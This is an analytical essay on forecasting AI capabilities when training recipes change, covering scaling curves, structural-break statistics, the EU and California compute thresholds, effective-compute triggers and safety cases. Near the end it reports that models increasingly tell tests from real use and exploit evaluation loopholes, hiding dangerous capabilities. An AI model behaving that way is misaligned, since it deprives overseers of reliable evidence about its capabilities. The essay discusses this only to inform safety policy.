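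Small runs also miss gains that appear only at scale, and reinforcement learning could easily produce such a gain. A small model that solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts will rarely have a correct answer to learn from. If a larger model solves it once in 10, about 81% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one correct answer. Someone forecasting from the small runs would conclude that reinforcement learning is nearly useless on the problems where the large model could gain the most.

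### Predicting from other benchmarks

An outsider who can test a new model can predict its score on one benchmark from its scores on others, without using compute, as Ruan and colleagues did. This method still works after any recipe change that gets more ability from the same compute, as long as the relationships between abilities stay the same.

Estimating a model's ability takes relatively few questions. For its combined mathematics index, Epoch AI used the same kind of formula as for its capability index, but with individual questions in place of whole benchmarks. If each question has a steepness of 1 and the model gets about half of them right, 100 questions give an estimate of its ability with a standard error of 0.2 logits. A forecast of 50% on similar questions would then have a one-standard-error range of about 45% to 55%.

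The forecaster has to assume that the new recipe improves all the relevant abilities together. Ruan and colleagues' successful test on newer models ended before the first reasoning models came out, so it provides little evidence about a recipe that mainly improves mathematics. Epoch AI's results suggest that the assumption can fail, because progress sped up on the mathematics index but not on WeirdML V2. Predicting a mathematics score from other mathematics tests is safer than predicting it from a general index. Both approaches require the model to have been trained already.

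### Counting models above a boundary

A capability boundary can also signal a change of recipe. Zhang and colleagues set theirs so that 2% of models should exceed it, and a new recipe would raise that share. The forecaster can count the new models above the boundary and refit it when there are too many, without knowing what changed.

The number of new models needed to detect a change depends on its size. Suppose the true share of models that exceed the boundary doubles from 2% to 4%, and the forecaster wants an 80% chance of noticing and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. By the binomial distribution, this requires about 425 new models, with the alarm set to go off if 14 or more exceed the boundary. The expected number is 8.5 without the change and 17 with it. If the share rises to 10% instead, 54 models are enough, with the alarm set at four or more.

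These figures assume that the models are independent, but fine-tuned versions of the same base model are not. If each base model has ten versions and their chances of exceeding the boundary have a correlation of 0.3, the forecaster needs 3.7 times as many models, or nearly 1,600. A public leaderboard of open models might supply that many in a year or so. Leading commercial developers release far too few, since only 17 models set a new record on Epoch AI's capability index in four years.

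Even with more models, the alarm can be false. The fitted boundary was off by an average of 1.8 percentage points for the models used to fit it, so an exceedance rate of 4% could reflect a poor fit. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. A forecaster who runs a separate 5% test every quarter has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm in two years.

After a real alarm, forecasters can refit the boundary by testing only some of the new models. Zhang and colleagues chose which models to test and recovered nearly the same boundary with about 20% of the usual evaluation budget. But an alarm comes after the change, and it gives no information about models with more compute than those already tested.

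### Giving recent models more weight

Economists have long faced the same problem in forecasting growth and interest rates, where a relationship that held for years can suddenly shift. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that forecasts made after such a break are often better if they use some data from before it as well. Old data bias the forecast, but a forecast based on only a handful of new observations is very noisy. Keeping some old data helps more when the break is small, when few observations have come in since, or when the data became noisier at the break.

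Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derive the best weights for the simplest case, a single shift in an average. Let n₁ be the number of old observations, n₂ the number of new ones, and λ the size of the shift divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The expected squared error, in units of the noise variance, is

1 + λ²·W² + Σw²

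The 1 is noise in the next observation, which no weighting can remove. W is the total weight on old data, so the second term is the squared bias. The third is the sum of the squared individual weights, which is large when a few observations carry most of the weight. The error is smallest when each old observation has the weight

w₁ = 1/(n₁ + n₂ + n₁·n₂·λ²)

and each new observation has 1 + n₁·λ² times that weight.

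This applies to a scaling curve if the forecaster keeps the slope fixed and lets the recipe change only shift the curve. Suppose there are 20 old models and 4 new ones, and models scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logit:

| Compute-equivalent gain | Error with equal weights | Error with new models only | Error with best weights | Share of best weights on old models |
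|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 64% |
| 2.2 | 1.74 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 19% |
| 4.6 | 3.82 | 1.25 | 1.24 | 6% |

Discarding the old models makes the forecast worse after a 1.3-fold gain. After a 4.6-fold gain, keeping them at full weight would make the forecast very inaccurate, and even the best weighting is barely more accurate than using the new models alone.

The best weights depend on the date and size of the break, which forecasters usually have to estimate. Pesaran and colleagues found that these estimates are often too imprecise to be useful, and that getting the date right generally matters more than getting the size right, so they also derived weights that average over all possible break dates. In forecasts of economic growth in nine industrial countries, these weights gave the largest improvement over equal weighting, while methods that relied on an estimated date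 did poorly. AI forecasters have a slight advantage because they know when the first reasoning models came out. Even so, Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the 2024 break in its capability index spans 17 months.

If a relationship changes a little all the time, the best weights are close to those of exponential smoothing, in which each observation counts for a fixed fraction less than the one after it. This weighting would suit steady improvements in data better than the arrival of reasoning models.

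Other tests of window selection come from settings with far more data. In simulations, *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) finds that choosing the window cuts the typical error by at least 28% compared with using the full sample when there is a break, and makes almost no difference when there is none. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) illustrates its method with a break halfway through 500 observations, which leaves 250 from the new regime, whereas a forecaster of frontier models might have seven.

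A short window can also fall in an unusually calm period. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) gives the example of the financial crisis, when models fitted to recent, stable years understated the risk. It concludes that there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose the window. The forecasts of the capability index from early 2024 had a similar problem, since the line through only the two latest records had by far the largest error.

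### Learned extrapolators

All these methods start from a formula that someone chose. Hu and colleagues instead trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to continue the learning curves of language models. They trained it on the same 144 small pretraining runs that they used to fit the usual logistic curves from loss to accuracy. To forecast a new run, it uses three inputs:

- the model's accuracy on the task at each checkpoint so far,
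- the amount of compute between checkpoints,
- the probabilities that the model now assigns to 256,000 individual tokens of held-out text, instead of their average loss.

NeuNeu then estimates five quantiles of the model's accuracy at a later point in training. Given the first fifth of each test run, it had an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the logistic curve, even though the curve was given the true future loss. NeuNeu also picked the better of two training configurations 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the logistic curve.

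NeuNeu was also the most accurate method on the Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid-7B runs, which the logistic curve predicted worst. It can adjust to a new recipe because its input includes the earlier part of the run. Most of its advantage came from the accuracy record, and a version without token probabilities achieved about 90% of the improvement.

The method therefore assumes that learning curves under the new recipe continue in ways that resemble past ones. Its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the actual results, which is good calibration on average, but calibration could be worse for unfamiliar architectures. The forecasts also extend only from the first fifth of a run to its end, a fivefold increase in compute. A developer can use them to decide whether to stop a run early, but not to predict a run that hasn't started. The tests didn't cover tasks in which models write their own answers, or reinforcement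 learning after pretraining.

### Intervals that widen after a miss

A forecaster can adjust the interval around the central forecast instead of improving the forecast itself. Conformal prediction sets the width of the interval from the sizes of past errors. With 19 past errors, a 90% interval extends on each side by the size of the 18th smallest error. If the next error comes from the same population as the others, it is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks by size, so the interval contains the result at least 18 times in 20.

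A change of recipe violates that assumption. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore adjust the interval after every forecast:

α_next = α_now + γ·(α − miss)

Here α is the intended miss rate, say 10%, and α_now is the rate used to set the current interval. "Miss" is 1 if the result fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α_now and widens the next interval, while a success raises α_now and narrows the next interval slightly. γ sets the size of the adjustment. In forecasts of stock-market volatility, this method kept coverage over two-year periods close to 90%, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis, when fixed settings failed badly.

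The average miss rate comes with a guarantee that requires no assumptions about the data. After T forecasts, it differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(T·γ)

where α₁ is the starting rate. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005, for which the limit is 181/T if α₁ is 10%. It takes 3,620 forecasts to guarantee an average within 5 percentage points of the target. With γ = 0.1, the limit is 10/T. For the 17 record-setting models on the capability index, that guarantees only that the average miss rate is within 59 points of 10%.

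Faster adjustment also makes the intervals erratic. With γ = 0.1, two misses in a row lower the rate from 10% to −8%, which makes the interval infinite. It stays infinite for the next eight releases because each success raises the rate by only one point. With γ = 0.005, it would take 23 misses in a row to make the interval infinite.

Neither setting protects the first forecast after a break, because the forecaster sets its interval before seeing a miss. If past errors were all below 0.8 on the logit scale and a new recipe adds 1.5, the first model trained with it will probably fall outside the interval.

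In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) distinguish average coverage from coverage at each moment, which always requires some assumption about the data. Enforcing average coverage too strictly can harm coverage at each moment. Perfect 90% intervals would miss an average of 10 times in 100 forecasts, with a standard deviation of 3. A method that forces the count closer to 10 has to make some intervals too wide and others too narrow, even when nothing has changed. They prove that, in stable conditions, this harm becomes significant if the permitted gap between average and intended coverage shrinks faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts.

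Later methods adapt faster, but they still need results from after the change. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes a method that recalculates past errors as new data arrive, but its guarantee covers only the long run. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) derives limits on coverage errors over shorter periods, but these can be turned into a statement about coverage only if the chance of a miss varies smoothly with the chosen rate.

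### Putting breaks into the forecast

The remaining method treats future breaks as something to forecast. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, developed a version for economic data:

1. They divide the past into regimes and estimate a separate relationship for each.
2. They estimate the chance of a new break from how long past regimes lasted.
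3. They fit a distribution to the past regimes' parameters and draw the parameters of any future regime from it.
4. They average the forecasts over all possible numbers and dates of future breaks.

They tested this on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills. Data from 1947 to 1997 contained six breaks. Over the next five years, their method's typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to the whole sample and 2.00 for one fitted to the latest five years. But all 60 forecasts started from December 1997, and a large part of the advantage came from a single fall in interest rates after 2000, so together they count as one success.

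The method needs to be adapted for AI. Interest rates tend to return to levels seen before, so past regimes are a reasonable guide to the level of the next one. But developers mostly keep improvements to their recipes, so the gains accumulate. A forecaster should therefore draw the size of the next gain from a distribution and add it to the gains already made.

Suppose the chance of a break is 25% each year, with at most one break a year, and each break is worth a tenfold increase in compute. The chance of at least one in two years is

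1 − 0.75² = 0.4375, or about 44%

The chance of exactly one break is 37.5%, and the chance of exactly two is 6.25%. If the forecast under a fixed recipe is 50%, one break raises it to 82% and two raise it to 95%.

Ordinary forecasting error comes on top of this. If its standard deviation is 0.5 in the logit, the 90% interval without breaks is 31% to 69%. Allowing for breaks raises the upper end to 94% but the lower end only to 34%. A forecaster who ignored breaks would put the chance of a score above 80% at 0.3%, instead of 29%.

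The fixed-recipe forecast must exclude the average effect of past breaks. If the forecaster extends a trend that rose partly because of earlier recipe changes and then adds new breaks, they will count some of the progress from recipe changes twice.

The record supports either number only very weakly. Epoch AI's analysis of its capability index found one break in four years, a rate of 25% a year. But with so little data, the 90% confidence interval for the yearly chance runs from 1% to 75%, which puts the chance of at least one break in two years anywhere from 3% to 94%. Even the one break is debatable, because it doesn't meet the strict definition of a regime change.

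The tenfold gain also comes mainly from one event, the arrival of reasoning models. Ho and Berg's estimates for one pair of Claude models ranged from 1 to 100, depending on the benchmark. The chance that the score in the example exceeds 80% depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Yearly chance of a break | Threefold gain per break | Tenfold gain | Thirtyfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
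| 25% | 7% | 29% | 42% |
| 50% | 18% | 55% | 73% |

All nine combinations are reasonable interpretations of the record, so publishing only the middle value hides most of the uncertainty. Publishing the whole table at least shows readers which assumptions they would have to defend if they chose a particular value.

### Whether past data can bound an unseen recipe

There is a general argument that no method can set a reliable upper limit on the score of a model trained with an unseen recipe, if the method uses only past data:

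1. A forecaster who uses only past data must state the same limit in every possible future that follows the same past.
2. Nobody has trained a model with the unseen recipe, so the same past could precede a recipe with any compute-equivalent gain.
3. For any limit below the maximum score, a large enough gain would carry the score past it.
4. In some possible futures, therefore, the limit fails, and the past data alone can't determine how likely those futures are.

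The first premise follows from what it means to use only past data. The third is arithmetic, unless faulty questions lower the benchmark's ceiling. If the fixed-recipe forecast is 50% and the limit is 95%, a gain of more than 92-fold is enough.

Statisticians working on breaks reach compatible conclusions. Pesaran and Timmermann derive their best window by assuming that no break occurs in the forecast period. They note that without this assumption, the forecaster would need to consider the distribution from which the new relationship comes. Gui and colleagues also need an assumption about the data to guarantee coverage at a particular moment.

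The second premise is the disputable one. A gain can be possible without being likely, and past recipe changes are evidence about future ones. An insurer can't rule out a storm larger than any on record, but can still estimate its probability. If the next gain comes from the same population as the previous n gains, the chance that it is larger than all of them is 1/(n + 1).

This reply is correct but limited, and a forecaster would need many past breaks to bound the next gain with confidence. The chance that the next break brings a larger gain than any before it is 50% after one break and 20% after four. A forecaster would need 19 comparable breaks to be 95% confident that the next gain won't exceed the largest so far.

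The reply also assumes that future recipe changes will resemble past ones, which past data can't confirm. Future gains might be smaller because developers have already found the easiest improvements, or larger because they have more compute for experiments and AI systems to help with the research. The argument therefore rules out a guaranteed forecast, but forecasters can still give a probability if they state how they expect future changes to resemble past ones.

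A forecaster can narrow the range further with information that isn't in the record of released models. Results from small runs with the next recipe are probably the most useful, and the recipe's developer may have them months before anyone else knows it exists.

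## Safety rules and safety cases that rely on training compute

Regulators rarely see a developer's small runs, so they have based several rules on the model's total training compute, which the developer knows before training starts. These rules assume that compute indicates capability well enough to identify the models that need extra scrutiny. How much a new recipe undermines that assumption depends partly on which operations the developer has to count toward the total.

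### The European threshold

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The company behind such a model must evaluate it, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that they did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

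The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how the threshold works. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A developer must estimate the total compute before the main pretraining run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep monitoring the total, because later training could still raise it above the threshold.

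The threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk, and a developer above it can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. The developer may support that argument with forecast benchmark results "based on scaling analyses". The Commission strongly advises adding details of the architecture, data processing and training techniques, which a reviewer would need to judge whether the scaling curve still applies. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. A developer whose argument is accepted must notify the Commission again if the facts behind it change substantially, which could easily happen with a new training recipe.

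### What developers have to count

As a general rule, developers must include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines apply this to several parts of a modern recipe:

- **Synthetic data.** Developers count the compute used to generate it, including any samples they discard, unless the data are publicly accessible.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The counting rules don't name it, but they include all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The answers that a model writes during this training are also a kind of private synthetic data, so generating them almost certainly counts. Training a separate reward model does not.
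- **Teachers.** Developers don't have to count the compute used to train a teacher model. Running the teacher to produce private training data does count.
- **Later training.** Anything the same developer does after the main pretraining run belongs to the same model and adds to its total.

The last two rules are hard to reconcile when a company distils its own large model into a small one. The legal commentary *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) concludes that the original model's training compute counts toward the distilled version. The Commission's broad view of what counts as a single model supports this reading, but under its list of exclusions the company need not count the original model's training compute, even if the original and distilled versions are the same model.

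California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed teacher models by also covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. New York has since amended the act to bring it closer to California's.

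A hypothetical model with 20 billion parameters illustrates what these rules miss. It is distilled from a teacher with 400 billion active parameters, then trained with reinforcement learning for a very long time.

| Stage | Compute (FLOP) | EU guidelines | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Training the teacher | 2 × 10^26 | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
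| Teacher writes 500 billion tokens of private training data | 4 × 10^23 | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Fine-tuning on the best 100 billion of those tokens | 1.2 × 10^22 | Counts | Counts |
| Student writes 10 trillion tokens in reinforcement learning | 4 × 10^23 | Almost certainly counts | Probably counts |
| Updating the student on those tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |

The model's training compute totals 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP under the European rule, which is 38% of the threshold. It reaches less than 4% of California's threshold. If distillation and reinforcement learning together gave a 5.6-fold gain, the model would be as capable as one trained under the old recipe with 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI roughly estimated a tenfold gain from early reasoning training alone.

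DeepSeek's R1 is an existing example of this gap. DeepSeek pretrained V3, the model R1 is built on, with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that R1's total was 18% higher, which would make it about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold. Yet R1 scores about 14 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than GPT-4, which took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

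The guidelines allow the compute estimate to be off by 30%. With the sigmoid used throughout, a 30% increase in compute raises a score of 50% to 54%, while a better recipe equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute raises it to 82%. Measuring compute more precisely would therefore do little to make the threshold a better guide to capability.

### When someone else modifies the model

A company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a change as significant if it takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model, because it expects a modification of this size to change the model's behaviour substantially.

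Smaller modifications can do that too. Qwen2.5-14B became much better at mathematics after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on R1's answers. If each of the roughly 800,000 samples had 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them three times, the fine-tuning used 24 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the 18 trillion on which Alibaba pretrained the model. DeepSeek would have needed 6 trillion tokens to reach a third of the original compute.

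The rule can also set a much lower limit when the original developer keeps its training compute secret. For the invented model, a company that knows the original compute can use up to a third of it, about 10^24 FLOP, before it takes on the duties. A company that doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it must instead use a third of 10^23, the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. Its limit is then 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 30 times lower. The limit also falls for a very large model. If the original took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a company that knows this has a limit of 1.7 × 10^26. For a company that doesn't, the limit is a third of the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, or 3.3 × 10^24, which is about 50 times lower.

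The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the one-third test, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. It may change the test as the technology develops.

### Too low and too high at once

Most of the political pressure has been to raise the European threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and an internal note listed a review among the year's priorities (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). But in April 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming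 test*).

A higher threshold would exempt models that are no longer near the frontier, but also more models that owe their capability to a better recipe. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the EU would have missed GPT-5, the most capable model on Epoch AI's index when it came out, if Epoch's central estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 is right. The top of Epoch's range, 2 × 10^26, would put GPT-5 above the threshold. A lower threshold would catch models like R1, but also many ordinary models that pose little risk. No single threshold can avoid both errors while developers use such different recipes.

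In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest setting the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and adjusting it regularly, rather than tying it to a fixed level of capability. If every developer's recipe improved equally, the order of models by compute would stay the same and the threshold would still select the most advanced ones.

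Recipes improve unevenly, and a ranking by compute would probably put GPT-4.5 above GPT-5. This error might not matter for a list of 20 models, since both would probably be on it. But the list could still leave out a small distilled model nearly as capable as either.

### Effective compute

AI companies had a similar problem in deciding when to repeat their tests for dangerous capabilities. In their early policies, they tried to account for recipe improvements by basing the trigger on *effective compute*. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, used a factor of two, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a factor of six.

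Effective compute is the compute that a model would have needed under a fixed reference recipe:

C_eff = g·C

Here C is the actual compute and g is the compute-equivalent gain over the reference recipe. Doubling both gives a fourfold increase. If each tenfold increase adds 1.5 to the logit of a model's score, a model that scores 50% could reach 61% before triggering OpenAI's rule, 71% before triggering Anthropic's and 76% before triggering Google DeepMind's.

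A developer can estimate g from the loss by finding the compute at which the reference curve reaches the new model's loss. This works reasonably well when the improvement comes from a better architecture, but it fails for reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at mathematics without lowering its average loss on ordinary text.

Measuring g with benchmarks instead gives a different value for each benchmark, from 1 to 100 for the pair of Claude models that Ho and Berg compared. If a new model had gains like these and also used 1.5 times as much compute as the last one, its effective compute would be 1.5 times as high by one benchmark and 150 times as high by another. The developer's choice of benchmark would then determine whether a fourfold trigger required new safety tests.

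Later policies relied less on this measure. Anthropic's October 2024 version kept the factor of four but applied it to areas relevant to serious risks. It also added a separate trigger for six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. OpenAI removed its multiple in April 2025 and instead covered every frontier model it planned to release, as well as updates and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability. Google DeepMind's 2025 versions called for regular tests of its most powerful models, with attention to any that might show an exceptional jump in capability.

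These triggers can catch a model that improved without more pretraining. But OpenAI has to run at least some quick tests to find an unexpected gain, and someone has to decide how large a gain counts as exceptional. A numerical trigger required less judgment, at least while developers could measure effective compute.

### A safety case based on a curve

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Before training starts, there is no model to test, so a developer might argue from the previous one:

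1. Good tests showed that the last model lacked a dangerous capability, X.
2. The next model will use k times as much compute.
3. A curve fitted to earlier models predicts the next model's score on a test of X from its compute.
4. The new recipe is similar enough to the old one for the curve to apply.
5. Any model that scores below a certain danger line lacks X.
6. Nobody will improve the finished model enough to take it over the line.
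7. The prediction is below the line, so the next model will lack X.

Suppose the last model scored 10% on the test, the danger line is 40%, and k, the multiple of training compute, is 4. If the log-odds of the score rise by 1.5 for each tenfold increase in compute, the curve predicts a score of 22%, which is 18 points below the danger line. A recipe gain equivalent to multiplying compute by 3.9 would raise the score to the danger line, and a tenfold gain would raise it to 55%.

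Different recipe changes undermine different parts of the argument:

| Recipe change | Premise that fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Better data or architecture | The old curve still applies | The same compute produces a higher score |
| Distillation | k describes the increase in compute | k leaves out the teacher's training |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | The old curve still applies | Pretraining compute barely changes while the score jumps |
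| Different preparation for the test | A score below the line means that X is absent | The same score can go with more or less of the dangerous skill |
| More inference compute or better tools | Nobody will improve the finished model enough | Users can raise its performance after release |

The first premise is also uncertain, because testers can show only that the last model failed with the post-training, tools and inference compute they gave it. If a new kind of fine-tuning would have given that model capability X, then X was already within reach, and the curve started from a score that was too low.

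A developer can use small runs under the new recipe to correct the curve for a constant compute multiplier, but not for an ability that appears only in large models after reinforcement learning. For distillation, the developer can count the teacher's compute or, better, estimate how much distillation adds.

The developer knows that it is changing the recipe, but an outside reviewer may not. A credible safety case would therefore list every important change made since the models used to fit the curve, with evidence about the effect of each. The reviewer could then check how large a combined gain the margin allows. In the example, it allows a gain of 3.9, a figure that a developer introducing reasoning training for the first time would have trouble defending.

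The argument is also much stronger as a reason to begin training than as a reason to release the model. If the forecast is wrong, the developer can still find out by testing the model during and after training, as long as it keeps the model contained. Once the model exists, the developer can measure its score directly, which gives much better evidence than a forecast.

### Compute as a first filter

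Erben and colleagues defend compute thresholds mainly on practical grounds. Developers can estimate compute before training, and outsiders such as cloud providers may be able to check the figure without seeing the model. Using more compute also costs more, so a threshold puts the heaviest duties on the companies with the most resources. Erben and colleagues consider compute the best measure available before deployment, even though its link with capability has weakened. The causes they name include reasoning at inference time, synthetic data and self-play training.

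Critics object to relying on one number. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, describes the EU's compute thresholds as a significant departure from the technologically neutral approach lawmakers began with. A neutral rule would treat equally dangerous models alike, however developers made them. The threshold can instead reward a developer for moving compute into stages that don't count, such as training a teacher. Developers may do this without trying to avoid the law, since distillation is attractive anyway.

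Outside checks are also possible but not yet common. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), an open letter to EU leaders argues that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about both compute use and evaluation results.

### Direct evaluation

A direct test for a dangerous capability avoids most of the problems with scaling curves. It can be used whether a model learned to find software vulnerabilities from more pretraining, a teacher model or reinforcement learning. Tests have also changed companies' decisions. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out, after testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A forecast that the capability was still absent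 could have led them to add fewer safeguards.

However, Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Passing a test is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the testers tried seriously to bring it out. Testing is also expensive, and because it requires a trained model, regulators can't use it to decide which planned training runs to watch.

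The *International AI Safety Report* doesn't support relying on extrapolation to fill that gap. It concludes that current trends are consistent with continued improvement through 2030, but that it is hard to predict whether the recent pace will last. Progress could plausibly slow or level off because data or energy runs short, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. That range is too wide for a safety case that depends on a particular capability being absent.

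The report also warns that policymakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Compute thresholds are a way to act early, and they do the least damage when they are used to decide which models to test, not as evidence that models below them are safe. Regulators could also require testing whenever a developer introduces a major new training method, even if the model's compute hasn't increased. This rule would have covered R1, which used less than half the compute set by the European threshold.
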